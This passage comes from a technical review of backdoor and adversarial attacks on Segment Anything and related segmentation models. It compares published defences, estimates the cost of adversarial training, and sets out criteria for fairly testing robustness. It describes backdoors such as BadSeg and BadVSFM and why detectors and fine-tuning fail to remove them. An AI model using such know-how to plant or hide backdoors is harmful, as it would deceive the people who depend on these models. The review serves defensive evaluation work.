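| Spectral Signatures | 97.9 / 88.8 / 53.2 | 0.820 / 0.866 / 0.890 |
| STRIP | 97.9 / 92.2 / 53.0 | 0.834 / 0.876 / 0.891 |

None of the defences helped much. Removing 30 channels gave the largest improvement, 5.9 percentage points for mask prompts, but made the attack stronger for point and box prompts. Fine-tuning on 10% of the data also raised the attack success rate for points and boxes.

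Fine-tuning may make a backdoored model more attractive to users, because it can improve normal segmentation with point prompts while leaving the backdoor in place. In experiments by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, it raised the clean mIoU for point prompts from 0.556 to 0.784, compared with 0.642 for the clean reference model. The reference model had trained for only five epochs, so the extra training may explain the gain. Performance fell only with box and mask prompts, though the researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly hurts normal segmentation.

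The paper doesn't fully explain some of these results. Spectral Signatures and STRIP are meant to find suspicious samples, but the paper doesn't report their detection rates or say how they raised the clean mIoU for point prompts above 0.8. Spectral Signatures normally works on the training set, which this attacker would keep private. For point prompts, PGBD and pruning five channels have identical reported scores, including J&F, possibly because of a copying error.

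### Backdoor defences tried on conventional models

Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested six defences against BadSeg on conventional segmentation models, but not on SAM 2. The next table gives the lowest and highest attack success rate (ASR) across six variants of the attack, including the one that turns cars into road. The scores without a defence match those for ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K.

| Defence | ASR (%) | Clean mIoU |
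|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8–98.4 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% of the data | 89.2–97.6 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, 5% of the data | 60.7–72.3 | not reported |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of the data | 49.0–58.1 | not reported |
| Pruning, 1% to 10% of the channels | 89.3–98.3 | not reported |
| ABL | 77.5–90.9 | 0.52–0.59 |

ABL is a training-time defence that relies on differences in a model's losses to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. In these tests the two sets of losses overlapped heavily. ABL lowered the ASR of the attack that makes the model label cars as road from 94.28% to 77.50%, and the clean mIoU from 0.631 to 0.588.

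The other three defences try to detect triggered images without changing the model. STRIP, adapted to work on whole masks, found at most 10.7% of the triggered images and did no better than chance overall. TeCo damages each image in 15 ways, such as by adding blur or noise, and looks for images where the effect on the model's output is inconsistent. It caught between 11.8% and 38.3% of the triggered images at its most sensitive setting and none at its strictest.

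Beatrix looks for triggered images using correlations between the model's internal features. It compares images that show the same class, so Zhang, Tian and colleagues first grouped the images by the class that fills most of each one. With this grouping, it found at most 8% of the triggered images. When they used the features for cars instead, it found 55% of them in the attack that turns pavement into road, but no more than 12% in the other five attacks. They suggest that changing the labels of only some pixels leaves too weak a trace in an image's overall statistics. All three detectors come from image classification, where a trigger changes the single label of the whole image.

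Fine-tuning with 10% of the data roughly halved the ASR on the conventional model but had no such effect on SAM 2. The two measures of ASR don't explain this difference. A model can avoid an empty mask by recovering only a few of an object's pixels, so counting empty masks should if anything have made fine-tuning look better on SAM 2. A more likely reason is that the first stage of BadVSFM trains the encoder to give triggered frames entirely different features, and fine-tuning on clean frames provides no examples that would teach the encoder to undo this. Planting both kinds of backdoor in the same model and fine-tuning it in the same way could test this explanation.

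## Why few defences exist and what a fair test requires

The five defences that failed against BadVSFM all came from research on other kinds of model. No one seems to have published a backdoor defence made for SAM, and researchers have proposed only a few defences against adversarial images.

### The shortage in numbers

*Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers on the safety of large models, has a table of attacks and defences for SAM and for vision transformers in general, the type of network used in SAM's encoder. The numbers of entries in the table are as follows.

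| Model | Adversarial attacks | Adversarial defences | Backdoor and poisoning attacks | Backdoor defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 17 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| SAM | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The nine attacks on SAM come from eight papers, because S-RA and T-RA have separate entries. The two defences, ASAM and Robust SAM, both fine-tune SAM on adversarial images. A later passage in the survey calls ASAM the only defence, which contradicts the table. Across the survey, 60% of the research is on attacks. Among the adversarial entries, attacks make up 57% for vision transformers and 82% for SAM. SAM therefore has fewer defences than the field's general focus on attacks would explain.

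The gap has since grown. The survey's table lacks at least ten attacks on SAM and its successors: *Segment Shards*, *Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything Model*, a region-guided attack by Liu, Shen and Zhao, the cross-prompt attack that Long and colleagues published with Robust SAM, VeSCA, UAP-SAM2, DistractAttack, AUV, UCD and AdvPCS. These bring the total to at least 19. BadSeg and BadVSFM raise the number of backdoor attacks from one to three.

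The list of defences has grown by one or two, depending on whether *Attack for Defense* (2025) counts. It is a borderline case because it removes harmful point prompts but doesn't deal with altered pixels. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) protects a SAM-based model that finds forged regions in photographs, using a detector for adversarial images and extra encoder components that correct the features. *GaRA-SAM* (Lee, Gwon and colleagues, 2025) and *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) make SAM more robust to degraded images, which is a different problem from a deliberate attack. Zhou and colleagues knew of no dedicated defence for SAM 2 in October 2025. This count could easily omit some papers, but defences would still be few unless it omitted many.

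Backdoor defences are scarce for conventional segmentation models too. According to *RePAIR* (2026), most are adapted from methods for image classifiers. RePAIR instead tries to repair only the affected pixels of the output and leaves the compromised model unchanged.

### The cost of adversarial training

The standard defence against adversarial images is adversarial training. It solves two problems at once:

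$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack such as PGD against the model with its current weights $\theta$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. As the weights change, the attack must be run again.

Long and colleagues argue against adversarially training all of SAM's weights because it takes too much computation and the model may forget what it had learned. *Safety at Scale* also attributes the small amount of research on adversarial training of vision transformers to the computation required. Neither paper calculates how much computation SAM would need, but a rough estimate is possible.

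*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) puts the computation needed for training with a $k$-step attack at $k+1$ times that of ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass to compute a gradient, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with ten-step PGD therefore takes eleven times as much computation. SAM's original training took 68 hours on 256 A100 processors, so adversarial training would take about 750 hours, or a month, on the same machines, which is roughly 190,000 processor-hours. The attack steps need slightly less computation than this assumes, because they don't need gradients for the weights, but adversarial training often needs more passes through the data.

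Adversarial training can't reuse SAM's stored image features as usual, because each PGD step changes the image and the encoder has to run again. Even if most of the weights are frozen, the gradient must still pass back through the whole encoder to reach the pixels. A developer can save this computation by making the adversarial images once and reusing them, but the model then trains only against attacks on its old weights, and a new attack on its new weights may still succeed.

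At least for the smaller versions of SAM, image size and the amount of training data are bigger obstacles to adversarial training than the number of weights. The SAM that Long and colleagues worked on has about 94 million weights. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, trained an image classifier with 85 million on two consumer graphics cards, using ten-step PGD. One of their datasets has images of 224 by 224 pixels, which make 196 patches of the size SAM uses, while SAM's input makes 4,096. SAM therefore has to process 21 times as many patches per image, and over 400 times as many pairs of patches in the four encoder layers where every patch attends to every other. Their largest training sets had 50,000 images, while SA-1B has 11 million.

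Fine-tuning SAM for robustness needs far less data than training it from scratch. If SAM's original training went through SA-1B at least once, one pass of ten-step PGD training over 1% of the dataset (110,000 images) would take at most about 1,900 processor-hours, which eight A100s could finish in ten days. Computing time is therefore a weak reason not to fine-tune the existing model, though it is a good reason not to train a robust SAM from scratch.

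### Lost accuracy and forgetting

Lv and colleagues provide clear evidence that robust fine-tuning lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They compared full adversarial training with HyperAT, their own method, which needs fewer resources. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at 8/255. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and Imagenette is an easy subset of ImageNet.

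| Dataset and classifier | Ordinary training | Adversarial training of all weights | HyperAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 97.52 → 0.00 | 87.22 → 48.55 | 85.54 → 50.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L | 97.50 → 0.00 | 89.99 → 49.59 | 88.83 → 50.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 90.71 → 0.00 | 65.43 → 25.90 | 66.04 → 27.22 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B | 99.14 → 0.00 | 87.89 → 60.42 | 88.23 → 65.10 |

Full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100, where the classes are harder to tell apart. But it enabled the classifier to correctly label about half of the CIFAR-10 images and a quarter of the CIFAR-100 images under an attack that made the ordinary classifier mislabel every image.

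HyperAT freezes most of the original weights and adds LoRA corrections. A small additional network, called a hypernetwork, generates a separate set of corrections for each of four established adversarial training methods. Each training step uses one of these methods at random, and the finished model averages their corrections. Lv and colleagues put the gain in robustness over full adversarial training at 7–8%, but on CIFAR-10 it was only 3.7 percentage points under PGD and 1.7 under AutoAttack. With two methods instead of four, HyperAT did slightly worse than full adversarial training under AutoAttack. It also recovers little of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Its achievement is to match full adversarial training while training far fewer parameters, 18 million instead of 85 million for ViT-B.

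ViT-L has 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-B but ended up about equally robust, so these experiments provide no evidence that larger transformers are harder to defend.

Lv and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, so the lower scores show a trade-off between clean and attacked accuracy on one task, not forgetting in the strict sense. Forgetting would mean, for example, that a SAM fine-tuned on street scenes gets worse at satellite images. This risk is more serious for SAM than for a classifier with ten classes, because people use SAM for its generality. Long and colleagues cite earlier work for this risk and warn that existing ways of adapting SAM tend to gain precision on adversarial images but lose it on clean ones, especially on SA-1B.

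### Prompts and masks without labels

Long and colleagues describe two unusual problems for an attacker targeting SAM: its masks carry no class labels, and an attack that ruins the mask for a point prompt may leave the mask for a box prompt intact. It seems fairly safe to infer that these problems also complicate defence, because adversarial training involves generating attacks.

With prompts, the training problem can take this form:

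$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta,\,p),\,y_p\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_p$ is the correct mask for prompt $p$. The training attack looks for one perturbation that does the most damage on average over many prompts, so each attack step runs the encoder once and the cheap decoder many times. This prepares SAM for an attacker who doesn't know the prompt. An attacker who does know it can do at least as much damage, since

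$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_p\,[L]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_p\,\big[\max_{\delta} L\big]$$

To train against that attacker, the developer would have to compute a separate perturbation, and so run the encoder separately, for each prompt. Training with 32 prompts per image would need 32 times as many encoder runs. The developer also has to choose the mix of points, boxes and rough masks, plus phrases for SAM 3. If the mix leaves out boxes, the loss won't measure how well SAM handles them under attack.

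The lack of labels is a problem mainly because it leaves the correct answer ambiguous. A classifier's training image has one correct label, but a click on a shirt could correctly return at least two masks, such as the shirt or the whole person. If the dataset's mask covers the person and the perturbation makes SAM choose the shirt, the loss is high and training pushes SAM away from a correct answer. If the loss instead counts only the best of SAM's three masks, the attack has to spoil all three, but SAM may still learn to give its highest quality estimate to a bad mask.

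One way to avoid both problems is to train the encoder to keep an attacked image's features close to those of the clean image, which requires neither prompts nor masks. This would be the defensive counterpart of Croce and Hein's attack on the features. Experiments would be needed to determine whether it preserves the masks well enough.

A simpler reason for the shortage may be that attacks are easier to demonstrate. Someone with SAM's public weights, 100 images and a graphics card can show that an attack works, whereas a defence has to hold against every attack a reviewer can think of, including ones not yet invented. No paper in this literature offers this explanation, but the next results suggest how hard that standard is to meet.

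### Adversarially trained segmentation models

Adversarial training can work for segmentation. Conventional segmentation models have to label every pixel, often more than 100,000 in an image. Croce, Singh and Hein found that earlier attempts to train such models adversarially had produced little or no robustness, and then trained some that were robust.

Their method, PIR-AT, uses an image classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet as the backbone, the part that computes the features. It adds a new decoder and trains the whole model against five-step PGD at 4/255. The table compares this with the same training started from an ordinary classifier. Each cell gives the percentage of correctly labelled pixels, then the mIoU, also in per cent. PASCAL VOC has everyday photographs with a few kinds of object, and ADE20K has more varied scenes with many more classes.

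| Budget ε | PASCAL VOC, ConvNeXt-T, ordinary start | PASCAL VOC, ConvNeXt-T, robust start | ADE20K, ConvNeXt-T, ordinary start | ADE20K, ConvNeXt-T, robust start | ADE20K, ViT-S, robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.9 / 73.1 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 55.3 / 14.9 |
| 8/255 | 65.3 / 28.2 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 24.5 / 3.3 | 26.4 / 4.9 | 33.3 / 5.3 |
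| 12/255 | 22.0 / 4.7 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 2.5 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

For comparison, a ConvNeXt-T model with ordinary training labelled 93.4% of clean PASCAL VOC pixels correctly, with an mIoU of 77.2%. A perturbation of only 1/255 reduced these scores to 4.9% and 0.6%. On this dataset, adversarial training gave a great deal of protection and lowered clean mIoU by about two points.

Starting from a robust classifier also shortened training. With two attack steps and 50 passes through PASCAL VOC, training from an ordinary classifier gave an mIoU of only 0.1% at 4/255. It took 300 passes to reach 59.6%, while PIR-AT reached 60.8% in 50. This sixfold saving doesn't include training the robust classifier, but several are available to download. A team building a new promptable model could start from one. Repairing SAM this way would mean discarding the encoder trained on SA-1B, which is the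 part people repairing it want to keep.

The obstacle to defending SAM therefore doesn't look fundamental. Convolutional networks and transformers can both learn to resist attacks, and so can models that label every pixel. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports better robustness from training on attacks that exploit how the parts of an image relate to each other. But the protection is limited. On ADE20K, the robust models lost about half of their mIoU at 4/255 and more than 80% of it at 8/255, a budget researchers regularly use to attack SAM. SAM also has to handle a much wider range of images than either dataset contains, and it's unknown how much harder that makes it to defend.

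### Testing a defence

DDC-AT, an earlier method that gave segmentation models extra network branches for adversarial images, looked robust when it was new but later proved vulnerable to SegPGD, a stronger attack. Croce and colleagues then tested DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC with SEA, their set of attacks. Perturbations of up to 2/255 reduced the share of correctly classified pixels from 92.8% to 0.2%.

SEA consists of three attacks with different losses and 300 steps each, and the worst result counts. All three losses give little or no weight to pixels that are already wrong, for much the same reason that ClipMSE ignores scores below −10. Each attack also starts with twice the permitted budget and then shrinks it, which helps the search when it gets stuck. These choices make a large difference even on a truly robust model. At 12/255, PIR-AT's model for PASCAL VOC labelled 28.1% of pixels correctly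 under SEA, compared with 45.3% under SegPGD and 56.6% under the older CosPGD attack, so testing with CosPGD alone would have doubled its reported robustness.

SEA is a strong attack but not an adaptive one, because it doesn't change with the defence. Croce and Hein's crop-based attack is adaptive. They designed it for SAM's optional cropping, and it weakened the protection cropping had given. Other defences require different changes to the attack. If SAM filters its input, the attacker should include the filter when computing the gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker should average over many of them, and if it has a detector, the attacker should add a term to the loss that lowers the detector's score. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had tested denoising defences for segmentation only with limited attacks, and that similar defences for classifiers had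 already failed stronger tests.

An adaptive attack can also be weaker than the original attack. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SAM 3's output heads as a defence against their universal pattern. The defended model's average precision was 60.62% on clean images and 20.84% on images with the original pattern. When they retrained the pattern against the defended model, average precision was 32.28%, so the attack made with more knowledge did less damage. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original pattern, so the model's average precision under attack is at most 20.84%, and the retrained attack needed more or better optimisation. A fair test should include the old attacks alongside the adaptive ones and report the lowest score.

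Some defences stop PGD by hiding the gradient. If a filter rounds pixel values to a few levels, a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow, although images that fool the model still exist. One check is to raise the perturbation budget until the attack can change the image almost without limit. If the model still scores well, the score reflects a failed attack rather than a robust model. Another check is to use attacks that don't need the defended model's gradients, such as perturbations computed on the public SAM. If these do more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box result is unreliable. SEA has no black-box attack, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that it could overestimate the robustness of defences that hide gradients, though they say this is rarely a problem with adversarial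 training.

The test should also include attacks the defence was not trained on. For a SAM fine-tuned against perturbations that erase masks, these could be an attack on the image features and a universal pattern. Lv and colleagues note that LoRA corrections trained on one attack method may work against that kind of attack but leave the model open to others.

A defence needs a separate score for each type of prompt. Long and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the overlap with the clean mask falls below 0.5 for both a point and a box. This standard is strict for their attack but would be too lenient for a defence. If an attack ruined every mask for points and none for boxes, its success rate would be zero, and the defence would look perfect despite failing for every point prompt.

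Testing at several perturbation budgets is equally important. PIR-AT's mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 64.9% at 4/255 but 5.5% at 12/255, so either number alone would mislead. For SAM, a reasonable range runs from 1/255, which is enough to cause most of the damage in Croce and Hein's attack, to the 10/255 common in work on universal patterns.

Readers need scores for both the original and the defended SAM, each with and without an attack, on the same images and prompts. Suppose a defence raises the attacked mIoU from 10% to 40% but lowers the clean mIoU from 80% to 65%. A website that accepts pictures from strangers might tolerate that loss, but a laboratory that segments only its own microscope images would lose 15 points of clean mIoU for protection it may never need. Some of the clean test images should be of kinds that the fine-tuning left out, because forgetting would show up there first.

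## Tuning on generated adversarial images and on degraded images

Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) built ASAM by fine-tuning SAM on realistic images that an image generator had altered to raise SAM's error. They took the idea from language processing, where training on natural-looking adversarial examples had worked. *Safety at Scale* lists ASAM as a defence, but its developers built it to segment ordinary images better, not to resist attacks.

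### How ASAM makes its training images

The generator is Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture is left. It works on a latent, a compressed set of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. ASAM first runs the denoising process backwards on a photograph from SA-1B to find the noisy latent $z$ from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the photograph.

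ASAM then looks for a small change to this latent that makes SAM fail on the resulting picture:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f(G(z+\delta),\,p),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\kappa$$

Here $G$ turns a latent into a picture, $f$ is SAM, $p$ is the prompt and $y$ is the photograph's annotated mask. The limit $\kappa$ of 0.02 applies to the latent rather than the pixels, so it can't be compared with a pixel budget such as 8/255. A small change to the latent can alter an object's colour or texture across its whole surface.

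An exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. In their *Supplementary Material for ASAM* (2024), Li and colleagues describe a shortcut. Diffusion models relate the clean latent $x_0$ to the noisy one $x_t$ by

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains. If $\epsilon$ stays fixed, the derivative of $x_0$ with respect to $x_t$ is $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, or about 14.58 at the noisiest step. ASAM replaces the whole chain of denoising steps with this constant.

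Multiplying a gradient by a positive constant changes its length but not its direction, so ASAM finds the change to the finished picture that would most degrade SAM's output and moves the noisy latent in that direction. Stable Diffusion estimates the noise from the latent, so the estimate changes when the latent does, but the shortcut does not account for this. The search will usually find pictures that are harder for SAM than the original, but probably not the hardest ones within the limit.

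The new picture also has to match the old mask, or training on it would teach SAM the wrong outline. ASAM uses ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that guides it with a second image, here the mask, so the objects keep their outlines while their appearance changes. The limit on the latent and Stable Diffusion's training on real pictures help keep the result realistic. In some published examples, the object looks more like its background than it did before, and in others the picture has finer detail than the original.

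Finally, ASAM tunes SAM's output token on the new pictures and freezes all the other weights, including the image encoder's. The output token is a learned vector that the mask decoder processes with the prompt and then uses to decide which pixels belong to the mask. It makes up about 0.001% of SAM's weights, or roughly a thousand numbers in the ViT-B version.

### What ASAM's gains measure

Li and colleagues say they used 1% of SA-1B, but the scores in their main results match those in the supplement for 10,000 images, about 0.1% of the dataset's 11 million.

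ASAM's 14 test datasets include street scenes, camouflaged animals, microscope images of cells, recycling waste and boulders. With ViT-B and box prompts, ASAM raised the mIoU by 1.3 points on average. The table gives the mIoU in per cent on five of these datasets, for SAM and for three ways of tuning it on the generated images.

| Tuned weights | ADE20K | VOC 2012 | Cityscapes | COCO | LVIS | Mean |
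|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SAM) | 74.7 | 79.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| Output token (ASAM) | 75.5 | 80.6 | 56.0 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| Whole decoder | 71.9 | 79.4 | 45.4 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| All of SAM | 65.6 | 77.2 | 47.5 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 67.5 |

Tuning more weights on these pictures made SAM worse than it was before tuning. The gain from tuning fewer weights also shrinks as the encoder grows, from 1.3 points for ViT-B to 0.6 for ViT-L and 0.3 for ViT-H. Switching from ViT-B to the ordinary ViT-L, which scores 75.6% on the same five datasets, would improve the masks more than tuning ViT-B.

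More training images helped only slightly. With 1,000 images, the mean was already 73.8%, mostly because of a 2.2-point gain on Cityscapes, and 15,000 images raised it to 74.6%. The tuned SAM also improved two models built on SAM. HQ-SAM's average mIoU rose from 86.3% to 86.8%, and a shadow-detection model's error fell from 5.44% to 4.58%.

Li and colleagues also compared ASAM with a SAM tuned on ordinary PGD images, and ASAM did better. They don't give the budget of the PGD images or say which weights they tuned. Even with ASAM's own images, tuning all of SAM scored seven points lower than tuning only the output token, so a difference in which weights were tuned could explain the result. The comparison also used clean test images, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on those. The model tuned on PGD images could therefore be more robust than ASAM despite its lower score.

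The paper does not report ASAM's accuracy under PGD or any other pixel attack, so it provides no evidence that ASAM works as a defence.

There is also reason to expect little protection from ASAM, because it keeps SAM's image encoder exactly as Meta released it. A perturbation computed to distort the public SAM's features, as in Croce and Hein's attack, will distort ASAM's features in the same way. The decoder would then have to produce a good mask from those features with about a thousand changed parameters, which Li and colleagues tuned on a quite different kind of image.

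### RobustSAM

Chen, Vong and colleagues (2024) designed RobustSAM to make SAM work on foggy, noisy, blurred and badly lit images. It is unrelated to Robust SAM, which Long and colleagues designed to resist attacks.

RobustSAM trains on pairs of images. The original SAM processes a clean photograph, while RobustSAM processes a degraded copy of it. RobustSAM keeps all of SAM's original modules frozen and adds new ones that try to turn the degraded copy's features into those of the clean photograph:

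$$L=\|\hat F_C-F_C\|_2+\|\hat F_M-F_M\|_2+\lambda_1\|\hat T-T\|_2+\lambda_2 L_{\text{seg}}$$

The symbols with hats are RobustSAM's repaired values, and the plain ones are SAM's values on the clean photograph. $F_C$ comes from early and final layers of the image encoder, $F_M$ is the decoder's feature map for the mask, and $T$ is the output token. The last term is an ordinary loss that compares RobustSAM's mask with the true one.

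The module that repairs the feature maps first normalises them, which removes some of the overall shift that fog or darkness causes. It then applies a Fourier transform, which expresses a feature map as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. Chen and colleagues assume that degradation mainly affects the strengths and that the positions hold the structure of the scene, so the module filters only the strengths before transforming the result back into a feature map.

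For training and testing, Chen and colleagues collected 43,000 images from seven datasets and made 15 degraded copies of each, for a total of 688,000 images including the originals. The degradations include snow, rain, several kinds of noise and blur, low light and compression. They trained on three of the datasets with point prompts. Training took 30 hours on eight A100 processors and used about 1.4% of the computation of SAM's original training.

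The next table gives the IoU in per cent for the ViT-L version.

| Test images | Prompt | SAM, degraded | RobustSAM, degraded | SAM, clean | RobustSAM, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRA10K (used in training) | Point | 81.94 | 86.09 | 84.02 | 87.26 |
| LVIS (used in training) | Box | 73.41 | 75.06 | 74.15 | 75.92 |
| NDD20, STREETS and FSS-1000 (new) | Point | 79.81 | 81.95 | 82.95 | 85.29 |

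RobustSAM scores higher than SAM on every dataset, but much of the improvement has little to do with degradation. On the three new datasets, it gained 2.1 points over SAM on degraded images and 2.3 on clean ones. Degradation lowered SAM's score on these datasets by 3.1 points and RobustSAM's by 3.3. RobustSAM clearly reduced the drop only on MSRA10K, from 2.1 points to 1.2, and its drop on the other datasets was about the same as SAM's.

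Chen and colleagues also tested real degraded images from BDD100K and from LIS, a set of photographs taken in the dark. RobustSAM raised the IoU from 30.56% to 37.17% with point prompts and from 88.08% to 89.58% with boxes. Restoring the images before giving them to SAM helped less, probably because restoration programs aim to make pictures look better to people. The best of these programs reached 33.13% with points.

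These experiments are direct evidence of the forgetting that makes developers reluctant to fine-tune SAM. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all of SAM on the degraded images, its average precision on COCO fell from 50.0% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning only the decoder lowered it to 14.6%, while fine-tuning only the output token lowered it only to 48.5%. Too high a learning rate could have caused part of the drop, so these results don't prove that full fine-tuning must fail. But tuning the decoder or the whole model also did harm in ASAM's experiments.

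### GaRA-SAM

RobustSAM needs a clean copy of every degraded training image, but nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment with and without fog. GaRA-SAM, by Lee and colleagues, doesn't need clean copies because it trains on degraded images and their true masks with an ordinary segmentation loss.

It starts from LoRA, in which each correction is a sum of simple matrices and the rank is the number of matrices in the sum. Lee and colleagues found that the best rank varies with the kind of degradation and from image to image. When they used the true masks to pick the best rank for each image, the scores were well above those for any fixed rank. Part of that gain is automatic, because the true masks show which rank scores best on each image.

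GaRA-SAM therefore lets the image decide which of the simple matrices to use:

$$\Delta W=(1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{16}z_i\,b_i a_i^{\top}+s\sum_{j=1}^{256}z'_j\,b'_j {a'_j}^{\top}$$

Each product $b_i a_i^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix, and the switches $s$, $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are each 0 or 1. The switch $s$ selects a set of 16 matrices or a set of 256, and the other switches turn individual matrices on or off. Small networks set the switches based on the image's features. In Lee and colleagues' examples, one layer used 155 matrices for a snowy picture, nine for a rainy one and one for a picture with elastic distortion.

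A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training adjusts the networks using a smooth version with added noise. In normal use, GaRA-SAM drops the noise, and each switch turns on when its value passes a threshold. The corrections apply to the attention layers of the image encoder, so they change SAM's features and not only how the decoder uses them. The added parts are about 27% as large as SAM.

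Lee and colleagues retested the older methods because Chen and colleagues had published no evaluation code. The table gives their results for ViT-L with point prompts. Each cell shows the IoU in per cent, first for degraded images and then for clean ones.

| Model | LVIS | COCO | STREETS and NDD20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 66.2 / 75.0 | 66.9 / 74.6 | 72.9 / 82.1 |
| RobustSAM | 75.6 / 80.0 | 75.3 / 79.9 | 75.7 / 82.7 |
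| GaRA-SAM | 78.5 / 82.6 | 78.9 / 82.3 | 80.0 / 85.3 |

Both methods reduce the loss from degradation in these tests. On COCO, the loss is 7.7 points for SAM, 4.6 for RobustSAM and 3.4 for GaRA-SAM. But COCO is not a fully independent test, because both methods were trained on LVIS, which consists of COCO's photographs with new annotations.

The two papers' figures differ too much to combine. For SAM with ViT-L and point prompts on the real images from BDD100K and LIS, Chen and colleagues report an IoU of 30.56%, while Lee and colleagues report 68.9%. With box prompts, Chen and colleagues report the higher IoU, 88.08% compared with 74.3%.

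Most of GaRA-SAM's improvement comes from LoRA rather than from the switches. On degraded LVIS images with ViT-B, SAM scored 65.0%, a plain LoRA of rank 128 scored 75.6% and GaRA-SAM scored 77.0%.

Lee and colleagues report their largest gain on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad conditions, where GaRA-SAM beat RobustSAM by 21.3 points. RobustSAM scored 67.5%, GaRA-SAM trained on synthetic degradations scored 71.6%, and GaRA-SAM trained on real images from BDD100K and LIS scored 88.8%. About 17 of the 21 points therefore come from the change in training images. The ability to train on real images is an advantage of the method, but BDD100K also consists of driving scenes, so some of the gain may come from learning what cars and roads look like rather than how to handle fog. Training a third version on clear driving scenes would separate the two effects.

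### Why accuracy on corrupted images says little about attacks

Neither *RobustSAM* nor the June 2025 version of *GaRA-SAM* includes an adversarial test. Chen and colleagues ran RobustSAM on 11,186 images from SA-1B, the same number that Huang and colleagues had attacked with PGD, but they compared only normal accuracy, which was 70.65% for RobustSAM and 69.17% for SAM.

High average accuracy on corrupted images can't fill this gap. Let $E(\delta)$ be the error that a change $\delta$ causes. A corruption test draws changes at random from some collection $D$ and averages their errors, whereas an attacker picks the worst change available. Even if both choose from the same collection,

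$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\big[E(\delta)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in D}E(\delta)$$

The worst error is at least as large as the average error, but the average doesn't show how much larger it can be. Suppose an attacker can choose from 1,000 changes to an image, of which 999 leave an IoU of 0.9 and one leaves an IoU of 0. The average IoU is about 0.899, but the attacker can choose the change that leaves an IoU of 0.

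The gap between the effects of an attack and random noise can be very large for images because they have so many pixel values. If a pixel's mask score were a linear function of the $n$ values in the image, with a weight of size $c$ on each, FGSM would change the score by $nc\varepsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they would typically change it by only $\sqrt{n}\,c\varepsilon$. The attack's effect would therefore be $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or roughly 1,770 times for an input the size of SAM's. If the attack lowered a score by 20, enough to move a pixel from deep inside the mask to well outside it, the noise would typically change the score by 0.011.

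SAM isn't linear and its inputs don't all matter equally, so the real ratio will be different. But in Han and colleagues' tests, a universal pattern still did far more damage than random noise of the same strength.

Foggy or dark images also fall outside the set available to an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, because fog and darkness change many values by far more. Even a perfect score on all 15 degradations would leave almost every change within that limit untested. Average accuracy is still the right measure for a car that drives in fog, because nobody chooses the fog to make the model fail.

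RobustSAM shares ASAM's weakness because it also keeps SAM's encoder frozen, so an attacker can distort the encoder's features using only the public SAM. RobustSAM's new modules then have to correct distortions unlike any they were trained on. They might correct some of them, but the published results don't show that they would.

GaRA-SAM changes the encoder, so a perturbation computed on the public SAM would fit it less exactly. This may not help much, because the medical model that Xia and colleagues successfully attacked using only the public SAM also had LoRA corrections in its encoder. An adaptive test would also need to account for GaRA-SAM's switches. Their thresholds block the gradient, so plain PGD can't optimize a perturbation to make the model use the wrong matrices, but an attacker could instead compute the gradient through the smooth switches used in training.

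RobustSAM's training scheme might suit adversarial images better than foggy ones, because its main drawback is that it needs a clean copy of each image, and every adversarial image is made from one. A developer could add PGD images as a sixteenth kind of degradation and train the encoder as well as the modules after it. This would be a form of adversarial training and would need the same extra computation.

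## Adapting a small set of parameters

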